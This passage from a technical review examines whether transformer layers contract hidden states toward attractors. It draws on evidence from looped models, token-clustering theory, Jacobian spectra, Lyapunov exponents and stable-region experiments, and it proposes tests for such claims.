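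A ρ below 1 doesn't guarantee settling either. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* found that a minority of random initialisations produced bounded motion that never settled. Dynamics still varied after training in Kim's experiments, where tiny looped networks learned to judge whether a signal was positive or negative and to remember the answer after the signal had gone. Ten networks that differed only in their random initialisation all reached perfect accuracy. As the evidence for one answer grew, the fixed point for the other answer disappeared in five of them. In another, that fixed point became unstable, and nearby states circled it about once every 42 passes. One network kept both fixed points throughout, and three had a single stable state. A network's good performance therefore reveals little about its dynamics.

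The five networks that lost a fixed point show another way a short stack of layers could mislead. After the fixed point vanishes, states still linger near where it was for a number of passes proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is how far the evidence exceeds the threshold. An observer who saw only thirty passes could easily mistake this lingering for settling.

Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, trained a small looped model on educational web text and compared its predictions after successive passes. The KL divergence between them averaged 0.39 nats at the second pass, 0.00054 at the eighth and 0.0000085 at the sixteenth. The median token had settled by about the sixth pass, while a tenth of tokens were still changing at the eighth. Spaces and line breaks settled earliest and content words latest. Because the changes in the state also shrank steadily,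 the states very probably approach a limit. However, these measurements follow only one run of each token, so they don't show contraction, which would require two runs to get closer together.

Updates can shrink relative to the state even when the dynamics are not contractive. In *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026), updates shrank from 0.324 to 0.112 of the state's length over six steps, which the paper takes as confirmation of contractive dynamics. But repeatedly adding the same vector of length 1 to a state of length 3 that points in the same direction gives nearly the same series, from 0.333 to 0.125, although this process has no fixed point and does not contract.

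Strong contraction is not clearly desirable either. In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) measured the largest Lyapunov exponent of models that repeat attention. This exponent is the average logarithm of the factor by which a small difference grows at each step. For x → 0.5x + 1, it is log 0.5, or −0.69. Normalisation lowered the exponent, but the best-performing models had values close to zero, at the boundary between settling and instability. Labovich's analysis suggests a reason. In an autonomous loop that contracts, the starting state's influence on the final state decays exponentially, so any useful information it contained is lost too. According to *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026), it is unclear whether continued motion in orbits supports a computation or merely delays settling.

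These models show that blocks of attention and feed-forward layers can have attractors, even when trained only on prediction. They are weaker evidence about late-layer convergence in ordinary models. Huginn's fixed points lie in the middle of the network, before the final layers that produce the prediction. The restarts also used the same prompt with different noise, so they show that each prompt has its own end state, but not that prompts with the same output share one.

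### Tokens that cluster within one prompt

A third phenomenon also goes by the name of clustering, and it concerns the tokens of a single prompt. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), each token is a particle on a sphere that attention pulls toward the others:

dx_i/dt = P_i ( Σ_j a_ij x_j ), where a_ij = exp(β x_i · x_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_i · x_k)

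Here x_i is the state of token i, scaled to length 1, and a_ij is its attention weight on token j. β sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens, and P_i removes the part of the pull that would change the state's length. The model leaves out the feed-forward networks and sets all weight matrices to the identity.

Attraction in this model reinforces itself because tokens attend to each other more as they move closer. With β equal to 1, two tokens at right angles each give 27% of their attention to the other. At 60° apart, the share is 38%. Geshkovski and colleagues show that many tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge slowly until only one point remains. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes the intermediate clusters as long-lived metastable states and adds that the choice of normalisation changes how fast tokens contract.

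*The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) proves that when every layer has the same weights, the initial tokens determine where the clusters form. All the tokens of the France prompt could therefore gather at one point and all those of the Eiffel Tower prompt at another, without the two prompts approaching each other. So convergence within a prompt is not evidence of convergence between prompts with the same output, or vice versa.

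The best real example is ALBERT, a language model that fits the theory unusually well because it uses the same weights in every layer. Geshkovski and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through it and found that more and more pairs of token vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, up to the last of its 24 layers. Running 48 layers strengthened the effect.

In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov and colleagues, 2026), the matrices that determine what attention copies are random, as they are before training. This randomness prevents the tokens from collapsing to one point, and two tokens may end up at opposite points on the sphere.

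Training can reverse the clustering near the output. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) adds a trainable feed-forward network to a noisy version of the particle model. Training with a penalty on large weights produces three phases. Attention first gathers the tokens into a cluster. They stay there through the middle layers because moving them would require larger weights. In the last layers, the feed-forward network can drive them out of the cluster to reduce the loss. This last phase is an escape from an attractor, which agrees with Oskin's finding that states spread over more dimensions near the output. The theory covers a very simplified model with a large number of tokens, so it establishes a possible mechanism but doesn't show how any particular language model behaves.

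Theorists often prove that such systems settle by finding an energy function that falls at every step, which rules out orbits. This approach has similar limits. Tomihari and Karakida point out that the usual proofs require symmetric weights, a single attention head and continuous time, and they only partly relax the first two conditions.

### Tests for an attractor claim

A fairly demanding test already exists for looped models. *Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* (2026) runs each model from six initial states, five of them random with scales from 0.001 to 1,000, and checks whether both the state and the prediction reach the same reference values. Checking both matters because two different states can give the same prediction. The paper's curves show the median over the six starts, which would hide a single start that ended somewhere else.

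An ordinary transformer allows no long run from arbitrary states, but researchers can put a claim about its late layers through a comparable series of tests:

1. Displace the last-position state at a late layer and check that R falls clearly below 1. The displacements should come in several sizes and directions, including those in which real prompts differ, and the report should give the worst case as well as the average.
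2. Repeat this at several starting layers. A displacement in the last layer or two has almost no chance to shrink, and one that shrinks across the whole range might still grow in some of the layers.
3. Split the state as described earlier and measure R separately in the readout part and the remainder, because only contraction in the remainder would support an attractor that is independent of the readout.
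4. Compare undisturbed prompts that should share an attractor with matched prompts that should not. Without this step, each prompt could have a private destination, as in Huginn.
5. Look for the edge of the basin. If "Paris" and "Rome" have separate attractors, states blended from the two in different proportions should mostly end near one or the other, with an abrupt switch between them. If the layers do not contract, the blends should stay spread out. The blends need to run in both prompts' contexts, since attention will keep adding information from whichever context surrounds them.

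The first test would exclude much of the existing evidence because it comes from undisturbed runs. This includes the tight clusters, falling angles and shrinking updates, as well as the states to which Chytas and Singh fitted their contractive maps. Jacobians, such as those that *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes for ordinary models, do describe the response to a disturbance, but only a very small one. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers along one prompt's trajectory predicts how such a disturbance develops while it stays small, but can't locate the edge of a basin or show that a second prompt would arrive at the same place.

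## Do late layers shrink differences between hidden states?

Researchers have displaced hidden states in several ways and followed the displacement through the remaining layers. In one experiment, the displacement shrank over the last few layers. In the others, late layers mostly passed displacements on or amplified some of them, and the clearest signs of recovery came from the middle of the network. An attractor independent of the readout would require displacements to fade in the directions that hardly affect the prediction, but nobody has yet tested whether they do.

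### Moving a state around a plane

Fernando and Guitchounts ran the most direct recovery test, using Llama 3.1 8B. They collected last-position states for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, two from each layer, and found the two directions along which the pooled states varied most. They then laid out a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, on the plane spanned by these directions. Finally, they ran the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", replaced the state at one layer with a grid point, and let the model continue.

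States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered better than those displaced at layer 31. Their paths through the plane varied less and stayed closer to the undisturbed path. The paper's abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, but "middle layers" fits the results better, because layer 23 is almost three-quarters of the way through the model and states displaced at layer 0 often ended far from the undisturbed path. No states were displaced between layers 23 and 31, where late-layer attractors would have to act.

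A further problem is how a grid point becomes a full state again:

h = μ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two directions, z₁ and z₂ are the coordinates of the grid point, and μ is the average of all the collected states. The replacement sets the other 4,094 dimensions to their average values, which erases almost everything the state contained about the prompt. Fernando and Guitchounts then looked for recovery only within the plane, where a state could return to its usual place without regaining what it lost in the other dimensions.

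They also don't report the ratio of final to initial displacement, so we can't tell how much of the displacement the layers removed. The experiment used only one prompt, so it can't show whether hidden states from prompts with the same output end up in the same place. The researchers acknowledge that such large jumps may not reflect how a model responds to subtler changes, and they suggest adding noise or swapping states between prompts instead.

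### A disturbance that shrinks near the output

*Chaos in reason* provides the best evidence for late contraction. The researchers made small changes to one token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and measured the distance between the original and disturbed states after each layer. The distance grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off through the middle of the network and fell in the last layers. The result was qualitatively the same in a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi model.

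Because they measured raw distance, longer states cannot explain the fall. A layer turns a small displacement δ into δ + Gδ, where G is the Jacobian of the layer's update. The squared length afterwards is

‖δ + Gδ‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖Gδ‖² + 2 δ · Gδ

The second term is never negative, so the displacement can shrink only if the last term is negative and large enough to outweigh it. In other words, the update has to push against the displacement. Adding the same vector to both states could not do this. (Some common software applies the final normalisation before it returns the last state, which could distort the final measurement but not the earlier ones.)

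The researchers think the fall reflects a sharpening of the model's next-token distribution. If so, the layers contract hidden states toward a target that the readout defines, and both explanations of convergence are partly right. But they did not compare the shrinking directions with the unembedding, so the contraction could be unrelated to the readout. The experiment also tests only the displacements that remain after earlier layers. A difference that first appears in a late layer, such as one that attention copies from elsewhere in the prompt, might not shrink.

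### Near-symmetric late layers

A layer's Jacobian describes how the layer transforms tiny displacements in every direction, not just those an experimenter chooses. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

In Llama, the middle layers look the most contractive, since only 17 to 30% of the eigenvalues of their average Jacobians have magnitudes above 1. From layer 20 on, the eigenvalues spread out again. This pattern is consistent with the network recovering better from displacements in its middle layers, although eigenvalues below 1 do not guarantee that a displacement shrinks in a single step.

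The Jacobians of late layers are also close to symmetric. A symmetric Jacobian stretches or shrinks displacements along fixed perpendicular directions without rotating them. The paper measures symmetry as the overlap between the 64 directions a layer responds to most and the 64 it writes into most. The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 by chance. In Llama, it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29.

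The main reason is the residual connection, which passes every displacement through unchanged. The Jacobian of a whole layer is I + G, where I is the identity matrix and G is the Jacobian of the layer's update. The size of G relative to I + G falls from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth. On its own, G is far from symmetric in every layer.

These numbers limit how much a layer can shrink a random displacement. At a relative size of 0.52, if G has no overall tendency to oppose or reinforce displacements, a random one grows by about 17% on average. Even if G opposes every displacement as strongly as its size allows, about two-thirds of the length remains. Several consecutive layers like this could still remove most of a displacement, but nothing in the paper suggests that they all oppose it this strongly.

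Late layers shrink some directions much more than a random one. The ratio of a layer's largest stretch factor to its smallest rises from 100–1,000 in Llama's middle layers to 100,000–1,000,000 in the late ones. The largest factor stays fairly stable while the smallest collapses. Each late layer therefore nearly erases at least one direction, but the paper does not identify these directions or what they encode.

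### Funnelling is not the same as returning

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers. They summarise the product with its effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry most of the response:

effective rank = exp( −Σ p_i log p_i ), where p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

The singular values σ_i are the factors by which the stack stretches displacements along different directions. The effective rank is 100 if 100 factors are equal, and close to 1 if one factor is much larger than the rest.

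For all the layers of Llama together, the effective rank is 6.7, although a state has 4,096 dimensions. It is 5.9 for Gemma and about 42 for OLMo. An untrained copy of OLMo gives 326, so training evidently creates much of the funnel. (The paper describes the fall in OLMo as two orders of magnitude, but it is about eightfold.)

Most of this funnelling happens early. Llama's last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436, and the true value may be higher because the calculation kept only the 512 largest stretch factors, which capped the result at 512. The low effective rank of the whole stack therefore can't directly explain late convergence.

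A low effective rank also does not imply contraction, because effective rank depends on how unequal the stretch factors are, not on their overall size. A map that stretches one direction a hundredfold and leaves 99 others unchanged has an effective rank of 1.1, yet it makes no displacement smaller. The effective rank is 100 for a map that halves displacements in all 100 directions, even though this map brings every pair of states closer together.

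In the trained models, amplification seems to produce much of the funnel. Fernando and Guitchounts removed the part of each Jacobian that can make a displacement grow temporarily even when all the eigenvalues are below 1. Without it, Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. Restoring it made the product of the Jacobians several orders of magnitude larger. If the layers were drawing every state toward one point, the product would shrink.

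*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) gives stretch factors for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one of our example prompts, "The capital of France is". From the input embedding to the final state, the two largest are 615 and 387, and the smallest is about three billionths. The model almost erases some differences and greatly amplifies others. Two prompts that differ along an amplified direction can have final states that are far apart, even if nearly all the remaining difference lies along a few directions.

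We would also need to know whether the readout uses those few directions. If it does, the funnel may preserve the differences that determine the next token, but otherwise it amplifies differences that have little effect on the prediction. The Jacobian products cannot show which is true because they leave out the final normalisation and the unembedding. Fernando and Guitchounts attribute an increase in alignment between the last two layers to the approaching readout, but they do not compare any of these directions with the unembedding.

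The Jacobians also leave out changes in attention, because each layer was run separately on a single token, which always gets an attention weight of 1. In a real prompt, a displaced state can also change which earlier positions it attends to, and this could either counteract the displacement or increase it. The eigenvalues come from Jacobians averaged over all the passages, so responses that differ between passages partly cancel. A late layer could therefore expand differences more for any particular prompt than the average suggests.

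### Lyapunov exponents over depth

The Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate used earlier for looped models, has a finite-time version for the layers from a to b:

λ = log( ‖δ(b)‖ / ‖δ(a)‖ ) / (b − a)

The fraction inside the logarithm is the ratio R used earlier to define contraction. If a displacement halves over five layers, for example, λ is −0.14. A positive λ means the displacement grows.

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) proposed a version of the Lyapunov exponent, which they call the quasi-Lyapunov exponent, in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*. They ran a 40-layer Qwen model on the sentence "Cats are animals", changed one of the 5,120 numbers in one token's state, and looked at the effect on the next layer. Most numbers counted as convergent in the shallow layers, but many counted as divergent in the deeper layers.

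The result for shallow layers does not show contraction, because Li and colleagues compared the change in each number separately with the original change. If a change of 0.01 in one number becomes a change of 0.001 in all 5,120, every number counts as convergent, even though the total displacement has grown to about 0.07, seven times its original length. The method is more reliable for detecting divergence, because if even one number changes by more than the original displacement, the total must have grown. The deep layers therefore amplified the disturbance in Li and colleagues' example, but a single sentence and a few chosen coordinates cannot show that late layers usually do so.

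Farid measured exponents at successive stages of training in two small Pythia models, using eight prompts of 16 tokens. For each layer, Farid found the direction with the largest stretch factor σ and subtracted the growth of the state itself:

λ(l) = log σ(l) − log( ‖h(l+1)‖ / ‖h(l)‖ )

Farid also calculated a rate for the whole stack from its single most stretched direction, without the correction for length.

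| Model | Stage | Average exponent of single layers, corrected | Exponent of the whole stack, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Untrained | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-70M | Trained | 2.32 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160M | Untrained | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-160M | Trained | 2.17 | 0.58 |

Training made every layer more expansive. An exponent of 2.17 means the layer stretches its most sensitive direction almost ninefold relative to the growth of the state. The whole stack became only slightly more expansive, because the direction one layer stretches most is usually not the one the next layer stretches most. For Pythia-160M, a rate of 0.58 per layer still compounds to about a thousandfold over 12 layers, although Farid calls the overall stretching moderate. Part of this thousandfold stretching comes from the states themselves growing longer.

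Stretching compounds across layers only if the directions one layer writes into match those the next layer responds to. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* finds that this match is no better than chance in most of Llama. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that in trained models, different layers respond most strongly to similar directions and write into similar directions. Both findings can hold, because the directions layers write into can still differ from those they respond to.

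Farid's exponents are evidence against uniform contraction, since a single stretched direction rules it out. However, the displacements could involve all 16 positions, while a test of same-output convergence should hold the earlier positions fixed. The exponents also measure only the most stretched direction, so they are compatible with the late fall in *Chaos in reason*, where most of a displacement could shrink even though each layer stretches some other direction.

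### Stable regions

An attractor should also have a basin with an edge. The experiments of Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, come closest to looking for one. They took two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", and blended their last-position states after the first layer. They then ran the remaining layers in the context of one prompt and measured how far the final state moved:

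d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

A and B are the two early states, F is the effect of the remaining layers, and α runs from 0 to 1 as the blend moves from A to B.

In Qwen2-0.5B, three pairs of dissimilar prompts gave curves that were nearly flat at both ends with a sharp jump between them, as we would expect if the blend crossed from one basin into another. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Three pairs of similar prompts, including sentences about "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave almost straight lines. The researchers then tested five OLMo and Qwen2 models on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages. The jump became sharper in larger models and with more training, and models with random weights gave nearly straight lines.

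The paper describes the regions as ones where the output is insensitive to small changes, but d measures the stability of the hidden states themselves, since it compares them after the last layer and before the unembedding. For the three dissimilar pairs, the researchers also checked the logit difference between the two prompts' top tokens, which followed a similar curve.

Stable predictions alone would be weak evidence that late layers shrink differences between hidden states, because a confident prediction barely changes when the hidden state does. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) derives the same effect for models that feed their average predicted embedding back in as input.

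Janiak and colleagues measured states but did not show that differences shrink. Their curves plot d(α) divided by d(1), the final distance when B completely replaces A. Suppose the early states are 1 apart and the final states are 50 apart. If moving a tenth of the way toward B shifts the final state by 1, the curve reaches only 2% and looks almost flat, even though the displacement has grown tenfold, from 0.1 to 1. A flat stretch shows that the layers amplify differences less there than at the boundary.

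The division also makes the straight lines hard to interpret. Janiak and colleagues suggest that similar prompts occupy the same stable region, but the line would be straight whether the final states were close together or far apart, as long as the distance grew in proportion to α.

The results also give little evidence about late layers in particular, because the blending took place after the first layer. In the 28-layer Qwen2-1.5B, blending after layer 7 still produced a jump, but the curve was smoother. This suggests that early layers contribute to the sharp boundaries, perhaps by determining which input word a blended state represents. That can't be the whole explanation, since a pair ending in "of" and "in" gave an almost straight line. Testing whether any of the boundary forms near the output would require repeating the experiment with blends at later layers.

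Rounding can create a different kind of stable region. Islam and colleagues changed Llama's input embedding in tiny steps and found that the final state usually did not change at all, but occasionally jumped. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough change is rounded away before the layers can act on it. *Chaos in reason* reports the opposite effect in its own measurements, where rounding errors hide any disturbance below a minimum size. Janiak's blends are far too large for rounding to explain their flat parts, but recovery tests that use tiny displacements should check for both effects.

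### Longer states and the final normalisation

When hidden states grow longer with depth, a displacement that no layer changes becomes smaller relative to the state. Aubry and colleagues examined 38 open models and found that training makes states grow roughly exponentially with depth. In the Qwen model that Li and colleagues used, state length increased by about 8% per layer from layer 10 to layer 38, which would make an unchanged displacement about eight times smaller relative to the state.

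The final normalisation turns this relative change into an actual one. *Chaos in reason* derives its effect on a small displacement δ of a state h with D dimensions:

δ after normalisation = (√D / ‖h‖) (δ − the part of δ along h)

In the two-number toy model, a displacement of length 1 at right angles to (8, 6) comes out with a length of 0.14. If earlier layers had made the state five times longer but left the displacement unchanged, the displacement would come out with a length of 0.03.

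Raw distance, as used in R, therefore shows whether the layers contract, and distance after normalisation shows how much difference reaches the readout.

Growth in the length of hidden states does not overturn the main findings. *Chaos in reason* reports a late fall in raw distance, which would be steeper if measured relative to the state's length. Farid's single-layer exponents remain positive after the correction for length. Li and colleagues made no such correction, but they compared neighbouring layers, where 8% growth makes little difference.

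Dilution affects all displacements, whatever output the model predicts. It can make any two hidden states look more alike, so it does not explain why states from prompts with the same output should converge more than others.

### Do prediction-null displacements fade?

No one appears to have published an experiment in which they displaced a late-layer state along directions chosen to leave the prediction almost unchanged, then measured how much of the displacement remained. Mudarisov and colleagues came close by displacing states at right angles to the most sensitive directions, but they recorded the effect on the prediction, not on the final state. The displacement could have faded or remained in full in directions that hardly affect the readout.

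The tiny stretch factors that Islam and colleagues report are evidence that some directions are prediction-null. A direction that the layers erase completely must be prediction-null, because a displacement that disappears from the final state cannot affect the next token. But many other prediction-null directions could pass through every layer unchanged, like the third number in the toy example, and these would not have tiny stretch factors.

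The Jacobians in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* suggest that late layers preserve differences in many directions that hardly affect the prediction. The readout depends strongly on relatively few directions, so a random displacement lies mostly in the others, and the residual connection should carry much of it forward. But late layers nearly erase some directions, and these could include ones that hardly affect the prediction. Cancedda found that the last few layers of LLaMA-2 remove a long vector from directions that the readout weakly reads, so such removal happens at least for one fixed vector at the first token.

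Researchers could test this with existing methods by computing the Jacobians of the late layers, with the full prompt as context, and comparing how much of a small displacement survives in directions that don't affect the prediction and in directions that do. They could then try larger displacements along the same directions to see whether any shrinkage extends beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the state.
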